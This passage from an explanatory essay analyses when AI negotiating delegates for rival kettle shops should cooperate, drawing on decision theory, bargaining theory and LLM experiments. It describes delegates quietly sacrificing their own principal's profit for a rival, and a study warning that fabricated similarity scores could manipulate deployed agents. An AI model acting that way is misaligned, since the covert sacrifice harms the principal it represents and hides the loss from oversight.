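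Adding a third party makes agreement harder. Finnveden describes a game in which two players can enrich each other at a third player's expense. If only those two cooperate, they gain $2 each and the third loses $2. If all three cooperate, the first two gain $3 each and the third loses $3. The three payoffs then add up to only $3, so no transfer can leave the first two with at least $2 each and the third with no loss. The pair would rather leave the third player out, and the third player would rather nobody cooperated. Kettle buyers would be in much the same position as the third player if they sent delegates of their own. Treutlein shows that when outsiders fall back on a Nash equilibrium, there may be no agreement that every subgroup is willing to keep.

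### How much a resolution reveals

Generality helps Finnveden's argument because a resolution that doesn't mention a delegate's circumstances is more likely to be shared. But a general resolution is little help in predicting what the counterpart will do. "Find a fair plan" is compatible with p = 0.3, p = 3/14, an equal split and, for someone who thinks fairness means counting everyone equally, a loss of 2 for A.

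Suppose that if this delegate resolves to be fair, its counterpart is 90 percentage points more likely to do so too, and that a counterpart that does so has a 70 per cent chance of arriving at the same plan and then a 90 per cent chance of sticking to it. If other plans bring no benefit, R is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.57. That is too low for either the equal split or the Nash plan, although the delegates almost always share the resolution. A narrower resolution such as "use the Nash bargaining solution" would remove some of the doubt about the plan, but fewer counterparts would adopt that resolution.

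Finnveden raises a related worry about whether a rough attempt at the procedure is good evidence that others will use more sophisticated versions. People also have options besides following this procedure or ignoring cooperation, so they may look for another procedure that suits them better. Treutlein also sees a circularity. A delegate can't work out how its counterpart would respond before choosing, because the counterpart is trying to do the same thing, and the counterpart's response may depend on what the delegate has committed to.

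Knowledge of the model causes the same problem for rules as for actions. If a delegate knows from tests that the model always applies the cautious rule to prompts like its counterpart's, R is zero. Updateless theorists can reply that a UDT agent would set the test results aside and choose as if the rule were still open. According to LessWrong, such an agent chooses the policy that looks best by its prior beliefs. An evidential reasoner who takes all the evidence into account can't set the results aside. The reply also needs a prior on which both copies settle on the same rule, and whether rivals would do so was the point in question.

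It also matters who chooses the rule. Soares and Fallenstein observe that someone who writes the code for an agent that will play a perfect copy of itself shouldn't make it follow causal decision theory. But someone who can change one agent after the copying and before the game should make it defect. An AI developer that trains the model behind both shops' delegates is in the first position, and a shop owner who writes a prompt for one delegate is in the second. So even if the developer gives every copy a cooperative rule, each owner will still have a reason to override it.

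To get around this, Fourny suggests that players stuck in a poor equilibrium could agree to act as if they predicted each other perfectly and write the resulting choices into a binding contract. The contract, rather than the correlation, would then secure cooperation in Game 1 whatever the value of r, and it would stop an owner from quietly changing a prompt.

### Sharing a model without sharing values

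DiGiovanni's objection is more basic, because it concerns whether agents with different goals are correlated at all. DiGiovanni doubts that evidential cooperation can guide action, at least for humans and early AIs. If agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, similar reasoning may be good evidence about their allies but poor evidence about the agents they would need to trade with.

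In an example from Finnveden, a huge number of agents want paperclips and a huge number want staples. The paperclip side can make six staples with the resources it needs to make one paperclip. When an agent follows the plan, others with the same goal become 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, and those with the other goal become 10 points more likely. Multiplying the sixfold advantage by (10/20)² gives 1.5, which is above 1, so the two sides can trade. If the influence on the other side were only 5 points, the result would be 0.375 and no trade would benefit both.

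The kettle delegates have two advantages over an agent dealing with distant civilisations. An agent that wants paperclips has to count the paperclips that every agent with the same goal gives up. A's delegate cares only about A's profit, so it doesn't have to count other agents' losses, and only its correlation with B's delegate matters. It also knows roughly what B wants, which is more than anyone can know about a distant civilisation.

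A stronger reply is that two delegates running the same model differ in values only because of their prompts. The same weights interpret both prompts, and a habit such as "look for a plan that the other side could accept" may be part of those weights and apply whoever the principal is. DiGiovanni's point is less worrying for such copies than for agents that developed separately, provided the instructions don't change which rule the model looks for.

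If they do change it, the delegates may still share a rule at a higher level. "Find the plan that is best for my principal among those that don't hurt the other side" is a single rule, and both copies might always follow it. In Game 2, A's delegate would then keep its price one time in ten. B's delegate would keep its price every time, hoping for A to keep its price half the time. A would get 1.6 and B would get nothing.

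## When cooperation is a transfer between principals

If two delegates each look for the best plan that doesn't hurt the other side, they may fail to agree, but neither shop ends up worse off than if both had undercut. Cooperation doesn't always guarantee this. In Game 2, where shop A gives up a lot by keeping its price and gains little when B does the same, mutual cooperation gives A −2 and B 9.

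An outcome is a transfer if it leaves one principal below the no-cooperation baseline and another above it. The baseline is what each principal gets if neither delegate cooperates, which is 0 in all the kettle games.

| Outcome | Payoffs to A and B | Total | Transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, both cooperate | 1, 1 | 2 | No |
| Game 1, both cooperate | 1, 9 | 10 | No, although B gains far more |
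| Original game, only A's delegate cooperates | −1, 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Game 2, both cooperate | −2, 9 | 7 | Yes |

All four outcomes have a higher total than mutual defection, but only two of them leave both principals better off. Asking whether an outcome is Pareto optimal doesn't separate them either. Mutual cooperation in Game 2 is Pareto optimal, because every other outcome is worse for A or worse for B. To find a transfer, one has to compare each principal's payoff with that principal's own baseline. (Kettle buyers lose whenever both shops hold their prices, but they have no delegates in these games, so the definition leaves them out.)

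### Correlation, reciprocity and kindness

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes three reasons to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two strangers from distant civilisations who meet through a wormhole. A player who cooperates takes on a 1 per cent risk of death, and a player who defects imposes a 2 per cent risk on the other. Correlation is a reason to cooperate if the two players' decisions have a common structure. Reciprocity is a reason if the other player tries to predict your choice and cooperates only if it expects you to. Kindness is a reason if you care whether the other player lives.

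Christiano measures each reason on a scale with a maximum of 1 and adds them up. A player should cooperate if the sum is above 0.5, because cooperating costs half as much as it gives, the same ratio as in the original kettle game. The evidential link r includes both correlation and reciprocity, since it doesn't depend on why the two choices go together. It doesn't include kindness, so let k be the weight a delegate gives to a dollar of the other principal's profit, compared with a dollar of its own principal's.

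If r is zero, kindness is the only reason left to cooperate, and a delegate cooperates when k × b > c. For the original kettle shops, k has to be above 0.5. Unlike a kind person, who bears the cost herself, a kind delegate spends its principal's money. Whatever the other shop does, cooperating leaves the owner with 1 less and the rival with 2 more.

Both principals can still benefit when both delegates are kind. If each delegate has a k of 0.6, both cooperate and each shop gets 1, even with no link between the delegates. But each owner would do better with a selfish delegate while the rival kept a kind one, so the choice of delegate is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the original game. In Game 2, two delegates with a k of 0.6 also cooperate, because A's delegate needs a k above 0.4 and B's needs one above 0.5, but A loses 2.

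Even with a perfect link, A's delegate needs some kindness to cooperate in Game 2. If it is certain that its counterpart will match it, it cooperates only if −2 + 9k is positive, which means k must be above 2/9.

Christiano thinks correlation and kindness can reinforce each other when a huge number of pairs face the same choice. Each player's decision is then evidence about what happens in all the other games, and a player who cares about everyone should count the costs and benefits in all of them. Something similar might apply to a model that acts for thousands of shop owners. In Christiano's analysis, which he calls very rough, impartial players may have a strong reason to cooperate and selfish players a much weaker one. A delegate that acts for one shop is supposed to care only about that shop, as a selfish player cares only about itself.

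### When a delegate overrates the link

A delegate can cause a transfer without any kindness, just by being wrong about its counterpart. Suppose A's delegate in the original game assigns an 80 per cent chance to its counterpart matching it. It cooperates, with an expected payoff for its principal of 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6. But B's owner has written a prompt that makes the counterpart undercut 80 per cent of the time, whatever A's delegate does. A's true expected payoff is therefore 0.2 × 2 − 1 = −0.6, and B's is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. On any weekend when the counterpart undercuts, A gets −1 and B gets 2.

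One bad weekend doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, because a counterpart that cooperates 80 per cent of the time still defects one time in five. But a defection is four times as likely from a counterpart that cooperates only 20 per cent of the time, so two defections in a row favour the lower figure by 16 to 1. A delegate that keeps no record of past deals can't learn from repeated defections, although its owner might.

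On average, a delegate with accurate beliefs doesn't have this problem. The probability that the counterpart cooperates if this delegate does is at least r, because r is that probability minus another one. So if r × b is greater than c, the expected benefit when the delegate cooperates is also greater than c. A selfish evidential delegate that estimates r correctly therefore never cooperates when it expects its principal to end up below the baseline.

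### When the choices match but the payoffs don't

In Game 2, A can lose even if everyone's beliefs are accurate. Both delegates cooperate, as each predicted, and A gets −2. A delegate that cared only about A and understood the payoffs would have undercut, so A's delegate must have had some other reason to cooperate. Its owner may have told it to do what is best overall, or it may be kind. It may also have acquired a habit of cooperating with copies of itself in symmetric games, where the habit does no harm.

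This sort of transfer is harder to spot than a betrayal. A log of the weekend would show that both delegates cooperated and that the total was 7 above the baseline. Someone would have to check A's profits separately to see that anything had gone wrong. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Choose Your Agent*, a study of people bargaining with AI help, that aggregate measures can obscure who benefits.

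### When a good rule turns out badly for some

A rule can also be good for every principal before they know their positions and bad for some of them afterward. For the shops with private costs between 0 and 3, the best common rule is to cooperate at any cost up to 2. Ex ante, before a shop knows its cost, it expects to gain 2/3. At the interim stage, it knows its own cost but not its rival's. The rival's cooperation is still worth 4/3 to it on average, so a shop that cooperates expects 4/3 minus its cost.

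| Shop's cost | Share of shops | What the rule requires | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4/3 | 4/9 | Cooperate | 2/3 |
| 4/3 to 2 | 2/9 | Cooperate | −1/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | Undercut | 4/3 |

Two ninths of all shops therefore expect a loss. A shop with a cost of 1.9 expects to lose about 0.57, while one with a cost of 2.1 expects to gain 1.33, because it benefits from its rival's cooperation and gives none in return.

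Lowering the limit doesn't fix this. If shops cooperate at costs up to t, each expects a benefit of 2t/3 from its rival, so those with costs between 2t/3 and t expect to lose. They make up a third of the cooperating shops, whatever the limit. Lowering the limit to 4/3 reduces the expected benefit to 8/9, so shops with costs between 8/9 and 4/3 now expect a loss. Excusing them too lowers the benefit again, and so on until nobody cooperates. Without side payments, a common rule that never leaves any shop expecting a loss would have to give up all cooperation, losing an average gain of 2/3.

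That seems too strict. People who buy fire insurance and never have a fire lose their premiums, but nobody thinks the insurer has wronged them, because they agreed to pay before they knew whether they would have a fire. The same reasoning applies to a shop owner who accepted the rule before learning the shop's cost, but not to one who already had a warehouse full of unsold kettles when writing the prompt. If the unsold stock put the cost at 1.9, the rule was a bad deal for that owner from the start.

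### Whether the losses even out

A defender of the transfer in Game 2 can reply that the principal who loses this time will gain another time. If a fair coin toss decides each weekend which shop is in A's position, each principal expects (−2 + 9) / 2 = 3.5 a round. The risk of being behind overall falls from one half after one round to 1 in 32 after five and about 1 in 100 after ten. Even if the coin is biased, a principal expects to gain as long as it is in B's position more than two times in eleven.

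This is a good reply if the roles do change. But a principal that is always in A's position loses 2 every round, so after ten rounds it is down 20 and the other is up 90. The average across the two principals is 3.5 a round whether or not the roles change, so an AI developer that looked only at the average couldn't tell whether its model was spreading the losses around or always imposing them on the same people.

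Many commercial roles are fixed, with suppliers mostly selling and their customers mostly buying. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, copies of the same model bargained with each other over supply contracts. The buyer's average share of the gains was 38 per cent with GPT-5.2, 54 per cent with Gemini-3-Pro and 91 per cent with Qwen3-Max. A firm that bought half the time and sold half the time, in deals of similar size, would get about half the gains whichever model both sides used. A firm that only sold would get about 9 per cent with Qwen3-Max. Both sides gained on average, so none of these averages is a transfer, but they show that principals with identical delegates can get unequal results.

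An updateless theorist might say that A's delegate should choose as if the coin had not been tossed yet. That could be a good policy for a delegate that wants to do well across all the principals it might have had. But A's owner hired it to act for A, and A can't end up in the better position through a coin toss that never happens.

### Paying the loser

If the roles don't change, B could compensate A with money. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is one way to set the amount. It splits a two-player game into two games whose payoffs add up to the original ones. In the team game, each player gets the average of the two original payoffs, so their interests are identical. In the advantage game, each gets half the difference between its own original payoff and the other's, so their interests are opposed.

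| Game 2 | Original payoffs to A and B | Team game, each | Advantage game, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −2, 9 | 3.5 | −5.5, 5.5 |
| Only A's delegate cooperates | −4, 10 | 3 | −7, 7 |
| Only B's delegate cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Neither cooperates | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

A player's coco value is the best payoff in the team game plus what the player gets when both play the advantage game as well as they can. The best team payoff is 3.5, and in the advantage game both delegates undercut and get 0. Each shop's value is therefore 3.5, the same as under the rule that splits the gain equally. Both delegates cooperate, and B pays A 5.5.

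The split is equal only because neither shop has a better threat. Suppose A could also sell kettles below cost, which would leave A with −1 and B with −5 if B undercut. Suppose also that B would do even worse by keeping its price. A could then get (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 in the advantage game. Its coco value would rise to 5.5, B's would fall to 1.5, and B would have to pay 7.5. Neither shop would be below the baseline, but A would receive an extra 2 because it could threaten to sell below cost, even though it never did so.

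The calculation also assumes that the payoffs are comparable and transferable. Averaging A's payoff with B's makes sense only if a unit is worth the same to both, and B can compensate A only if B's gain is something it can hand over. Dollars are transferable but not fully comparable, because $3,500 may rescue a small shop and go unnoticed at a large chain.

Someone has to enforce the payment too. If B merely promises to pay 5.5 when both shops keep their prices, B can undercut, take 10 and owe nothing. Two separate fees work better. Suppose an escrow service pays A 7 from B's money if A keeps its price, and pays B 1.5 from A's money if B keeps its price. If both do, B has paid a net 5.5. Keeping its price now gains A 7 − 4 = 3 whatever B does, and gains B 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 whatever A does. Both delegates should cooperate even under causal decision theory and with no link between them. (Real shops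 that paid each other to keep prices up would usually be breaking competition law, so the scheme is better suited to parties that can lawfully make such a contract.)

Fees can also remove the interim losses. Suppose each shop with a private cost receives 2 from its rival for keeping its price, the amount the rival gains when it does so. A shop with a cost of x then gains 2 − x by cooperating. Shops with costs up to 2 cooperate, the others undercut, and no shop ends up below the baseline. The average gain is still 2/3, but shops with high costs no longer benefit without cooperating. Nobody has to report a cost, since the fee depends only on the price a shop posts.

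This is easy because both shops know that cooperation is worth 2. Kalai and Kalai consider private information more generally and prove that players can commit to the coco value before they learn their private facts, provided that everyone will be able to see the payoffs from the actions taken. If the players already know their private facts, it is enough that everyone can also see the payoffs that the other possible actions would have produced, which is a demanding condition for two rival firms.

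### What principals gained in trials

Several trials of AI negotiators report each side's results separately, which shows who gained and, in one case, who lost. None included a game like Game 2, in which the highest total leaves one principal below the baseline, so they can't show whether delegates would choose such an outcome.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, both sides got zero if they made no deal, so a contract that lost money for one side left that side worse off than no deal. In trials where each model bargained with itself, the weakest third of the models accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle third in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest third never. All the agents had been told to reject contracts that would lose money. In 109 of the 138 cases examined, a buyer's agent agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The two models that didn't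 reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these contracts. These look like failures of arithmetic or instruction-following rather than generosity.

The stronger models in Anthropic's staff market got better prices for their principals. In two of the four runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial, given a median price of $12. They shifted gains from one principal to another but were probably not transfers as defined here, because the agents worked from prices their principals had given them and could decline a deal.

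People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku run. A principal who can't tell that an agent bargained poorly probably also couldn't tell that it had deliberately sacrificed their interests for the other side.

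Zhu and colleagues found gains both for people who made offers through an AI delegate and for people who didn't. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each chip worth a different amount to each player. In one of three games, players could hand a turn to a delegate based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. People who never used the delegate to make an offer in that game averaged 0.218 on a scale of possible gains, compared with 0.201 for those who did. The average in earlier groups without AI was 0.179. On average, then, the delegates didn't benefit their users at the other players' expense.

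This evidence is weak, though. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage of non-users over the earlier groups wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the rise in the whole group's gains when delegates were available. People also chose whether to delegate, so the non-users may have been better bargainers. And some individuals may have lost even if their group gained on average.

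### Loyalty to one principal

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives a way to describe what goes wrong when a delegate makes a sacrifice. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents that choose and one for the principals they act for. A control failure occurs when an agent doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents work badly together, even if each is faithful to its principal. Either failure can come from conflicting preferences or a lack of ability. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control isn't enough, because in some games perfectly faithful agents lose almost all the welfare their principals could have had.

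They measure welfare by the principals' average payoff. By that measure, (−2, 9) is the best possible outcome in Game 2, and mutual defection is a cooperation failure because its average payoff is 3.5 lower. Without a side payment or a part-time plan, A's delegate can avoid this failure only by acting against A's preferences, which is a control failure.

Perfect control and perfect cooperation together don't guarantee the highest total. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that the result is Pareto optimal for the principals, because the agents may weight the principals differently from the welfare measure. In Game 2, the weights determine which principal loses. If both delegates maximise the same weighted sum, they choose (−2, 9) when a dollar for A counts between 0.5 and 2.5 times as much as a dollar for B. Below 0.5, they choose (−4, 10), and A loses even more. Above 2.5, they choose (2,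 −1), and B loses. No set of positive weights makes them choose mutual defection. At exactly 2.5, they are indifferent between (−2, 9), (2, −1) and any mixture of the two, and some mixtures leave both shops better off.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses how Claude should negotiate for one person with an agent acting for someone else. The other agent is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude doesn't have to follow the other agent's instructions, should be courteous to it if it is courteous in return, and may treat it with suspicion if it turns out to be adversarial.

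This leaves some room for kindness. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests Claude should still give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation, but it doesn't specify how much weight. Even so, giving up 2 of A's profit so that B can gain 9 looks like representing B. Under the same document, Claude should also be open about any way it isn't helping fully, and should not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. A delegate that thinks A ought to make the sacrifice should therefore tell A's owner rather than quietly make it.

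### Weighing both sides with consent

There is a good case for delegates that count both principals, provided they do so openly. If owners don't know which role they will have in Game 2, each expects 3.5 from two delegates that maximise the total and 0 from two that selfishly undercut. An owner who knows the policy can also refuse it, ask for a side payment or hire a different delegate. A's owner would have good reason to do one of these if A's role never changed.

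Each owner would still like to have a loyal delegate and face a generous one. An open policy of counting both owners' interests therefore has to be a joint arrangement, which each owner accepts on condition that the other does. The owners also have to accept particular terms, because an owner who agrees to "a fair outcome" hasn't clearly agreed to lose 2 so that a rival can gain 9.

Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a version of this with a neutral AI and human negotiators in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. Pairs of people bargained over the sale of a web domain. One played a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the other played a small business owner. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For the others, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted.

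Yang and Nyarko argue that people have less reason to hide information once the price is settled. Before then, a buyer with an urgent deadline won't mention it, because the seller could hold out for more. Afterward, she can reveal it safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Both sides accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals changed the price in only two pairs, and the rest added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. People who went through this process rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the comparison group. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than money. The comparison group also had no interview, so some of the difference may have come from the extra attention.

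The veto matters as much as the neutral adviser. In nine pairs only one side accepted the proposal, and in one pair neither did, so all ten kept their original deals. An adviser that imposed the deal with the highest total could have made someone worse off. With a veto, the owner of A could reject (−2, 9) but accept the same prices with a payment of 5.5 from B.

Critics doubt that an intermediary can be loyal to everyone it serves. Yang and Nyarko cite the objection that a company's duty to its users conflicts with its duty to its shareholders, and the reply that the law already deals with people who owe duties to several principals at once. They think the objection is weaker when applied to an adviser that helps two people with one sale and makes no money from what they tell it. It is stronger for a model that acts for both shops if its developer earns more from one of them.

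Asking for consent can also reduce earnings, because people don't always choose the arrangement that earns them the most. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, 44 per cent of the players said they would prefer an AI that only gave advice, and 19 per cent preferred the delegate, although groups did best when delegates were available. Many of those who chose the adviser wanted to stay in control. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the delegate act on its own but giving its user a short time to veto each move. A's owner could use such a veto to stop a sacrifice, as long as the delegate showed how the move would affect A's profit as well as the total.

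## How language models respond to a counterpart said to be similar

An owner who can veto a delegate's moves still needs some idea of how it will act against a copy of itself. The delegate will probably defect if nobody tells it that its counterpart is similar. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Other researchers have told models that their counterpart is similar, let them learn this from experience, or trained them against copies of themselves.

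### Nine models and a similarity score

The most detailed results come from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, by Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues. Their main game is the original kettle game with 1 added to every payoff, so cooperating makes sense only if the evidential link r is above one half. The prompt gave the two actions neutral names and instructed the model to maximise its own points. It also gave a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. It described the other agent as having the same information and independently maximising its own points.

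Nine models gave ten answers at each score.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to none at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
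| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Ten answers are a small sample, and Haiku's peak has a standard error of about 15 points if each answer was either full cooperation or none. But a change from no cooperation to full cooperation in six models is much too large to be due to chance.

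These models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest rather than kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, and concern for the combined payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 per cent of answers.

A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to why it acts, but the models' responses to new payoffs support the same conclusion. The researchers raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10 while keeping the cost at 1, which lowers the threshold for r to 0.2 and then 0.1. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time from scores of 10 to 30 per cent upward. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the threshold, and it made no qualitative difference to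 the models' behaviour. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini switched at a score of 50 per cent, the original threshold.

GPT 5.4 mini and Haiku both defected at a similarity score of 100 per cent, although they accepted that the other agent would reason exactly as they did. They worked out that defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, and concluded that both agents would defect. They used the similarity to predict the counterpart's choice, but not to work out what that choice would be if their own were different. Causal decision theory supports this reasoning. Oddly, Haiku cooperated fairly often at 80 per cent but never at 100 per cent, where Hofstadter's argument for cooperating is strongest.

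Kundu and colleagues formalize the cooperating models' reasoning as an equilibrium concept. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers switching to another. It assumes that its counterpart will make the same switch with a probability equal to the score, and will otherwise keep the original strategy. The shared strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would raise a player's expected payoff. In the kettle game, a delegate that abandons mutual cooperation saves 1 but loses 2 if its counterpart does the same, so cooperation is stable at any score above one half.

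The definition covers only symmetric games, but each shop could still apply the test to its own payoffs in Game 1, where both gain from cooperation but A gains little. At a score of 50 per cent, A would expect to gain 1.5 by abandoning mutual cooperation, and B would expect to gain 4 by abandoning mutual defection, so neither matching outcome is stable.

Models also cooperated less when there were more players. In a three-player public goods game, the threshold was again 50 per cent, but of the five models tested only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60 per cent upward. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

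### What "80 per cent similar" means

The first version of the prompt gave a percentage for how similar the model was to its opponent. Kundu and colleagues abandoned it because models interpreted "similar" in at least three ways, which have different implications for r.

| Reading of "80% similar" | Evidential link r |
|---|---|
| The agents are alike in some general way, such as style or values | Unclear |
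| There is an 80% chance that their answers are correlated | 0.8, if correlated answers always match and the rest are independent |
| There is an 80% chance that they sample from the same distribution | About 0.27, if the model has no idea how often it cooperates; 0 if it knows |

The 0.27 is 0.8 times one third, which is the link between two independent samples from a model whose cooperation rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With the kettle payoffs, a delegate should therefore cooperate on the second reading and defect on the third.

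The final prompt tied similarity to reasoning about strategic problems, but it still didn't specify what a counterpart does when it fails to match. Most models that addressed this assumed it would defect. In that case r equals the score, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the score is above 50 per cent. A few assumed the counterpart would do the opposite of whatever they did. Then a score of s gives r = 2s − 1, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when the score is above 75 per cent. In one answer at 80 per cent, Haiku calculated expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which are correct only under this second assumption.

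Some models also took a similarity score of zero to mean that the players would make opposite choices. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Gemma never swerved at a score of zero, and the reasoning behind such choices was that a completely different driver wouldn't also go straight. If a score of zero meant only that the drivers chose independently, going straight would still risk a crash.

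Rewording the same score could change what a model did. When the researchers replaced "70% similar" with "30% different", and reworded the other scores the same way, Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini acted much as before, but Haiku now defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Two Gemma delegates could therefore receive the same facts and act differently if one shop's prompt stated the similarity and its rival's stated the difference.

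### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score gives a delegate a reason to cooperate only if it reflects how the counterpart is likely to choose. To find out whether models take this into account, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from one of ten tests both agents had taken. One test was about decision theory, and another asked about career interests, such as driving a bus. In two others, an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched.

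The source of the score made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the coin and dice scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when all the results matched, one about 25 per cent of the time and the other about 67 per cent. Gemini and Haiku cooperated based on random scores. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score, so its choices can't show whether it treated the random scores as noise.

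This experiment was slightly unfair because, whatever the score's source, the prompt presented it as a measure of how similarly the two agents make decisions, which gave a model that believed it a reason to cooperate. But the prompt also asked the model to think hard about how much the test mattered. In a real market, a rival could exploit a delegate that believes such claims by falsely describing its own delegate as similar. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents.

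They also calculated real similarity scores and let the models play each other. Mutual defection gave a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation a payoff of 2. The average payoff was 1.73 when the scores were based on agreement about moral dilemmas and 1.71 when they came from a personality test. It was only 1.02 when the scores came from very hard academic questions, on which the models often gave different answers. Models that rated each other's similarity from answers and explanations averaged 1.62 on those questions, because they rated each other as more similar than their answers actually were.

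Similarity scores based on two agents' answers to the same questions could badly mislead delegates that act for different principals. The delegates will be working from different prompts, which can make even copies of one model act differently. A more useful test would give each delegate its principal's real prompt first, then ask how it would act on each side of the deal.

### Shared reasoning and shared identity

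In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied seven models across more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. They were therefore responding to the expected correlation, rather than favouring their own kind.

This is what the evidential argument would predict, since r depends on how choices are correlated and not on who makes them. It also limits what owners can achieve by telling their delegates that both shops use the same model. According to Kundu and colleagues, Za's team told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. An experimenter can stipulate this, but two shop owners who prompt their delegates differently would have to find out whether the delegates would reach the same conclusion.

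Za and colleagues also found that models from different families could respond in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. Two owners who wrote identical prompts might therefore get different behaviour if they used models from different developers. Using only five to ten trial scenarios per model, the researchers could explain about half of the variation in that model's behaviour in new scenarios. Such forecasts would help an owner choose a delegate, but they would also make that delegate more predictable to its rivals, which would weaken the evidential link.

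### Learning that a counterpart is similar

Delegates could also judge similarity from experience. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents that planned ahead settled consistently into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues explain that, instead of a similarity score, these agents saw either a full record of their games with each other or a record of how each had played against the same scripted opponents.

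Meulemans and colleagues propose an explanation that extends their 2025 theory of agents that hold beliefs about themselves as well as the rest of the world. Such an agent first works out whether its partner behaves as it does. If so, it takes its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will too.

Suppose a delegate thinks there is an even chance that its counterpart shares its decision procedure. Suppose also that the two would make the same choice against a given wholesaler 95 per cent of the time if they share a procedure, and 50 per cent of the time if they don't. After five matching choices in a row, the delegate should be about 96 per cent sure that they share a procedure. A single mismatch would then reduce this to about 71 per cent.

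What the delegate learns depends on the kind of record it sees. The counterpart's dealings with wholesalers can show that the two reason alike without revealing what the counterpart will do in the price war. A long record of earlier price wars would reveal both, which would weaken the link between the delegate's choice and the counterpart's.

The theory replaces the Nash equilibrium with an embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given how similar the agents actually are. In a subjective version, each agent does as well as it can given its own beliefs about their similarity. Meulemans and colleagues proved in 2025 that their idealised agents come close to a subjective equilibrium, provided the true account of the world is among the hypotheses the agents consider.

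The difference between the two versions could matter to a principal. Suppose both delegates in Game 1 always cooperate, each believing that if it undercut, the other would too. Neither undercuts, so neither finds out whether this is true. If B's delegate would have cooperated anyway, shop A has been earning 1 when it could have earned 5.

The 2025 paper sums up its principle as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations", but delegates with different principals may not be in similar situations. Two delegates could learn from a hundred games with equal payoffs that they think alike, yet each would still have little evidence about what the other would do with four times as much to lose.

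### Training that rewards defection

Training can undermine cooperation between copies even when they have identical prompts and equal payoffs. Researchers recently trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts with the same payoffs as the original kettle game. In one prompt, two vendors each decide whether to hold or slash a price. Kimi plays one vendor, and a copy with the same weights and the same prompt plays the other. Before training had much effect, Kimi worked through the argument for slashing the price but chose to hold, because its copy would do the same.

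The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then strengthened answers that beat the group's average and weakened those that fell below it. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate:

- A cooperator faces 11 cooperators among the other 15 and scores 2 × 11/15 − 1 = 0.47.
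- A defector faces 12 cooperators and scores 2 × 12/15 = 1.60.
- The group's average is 0.75.

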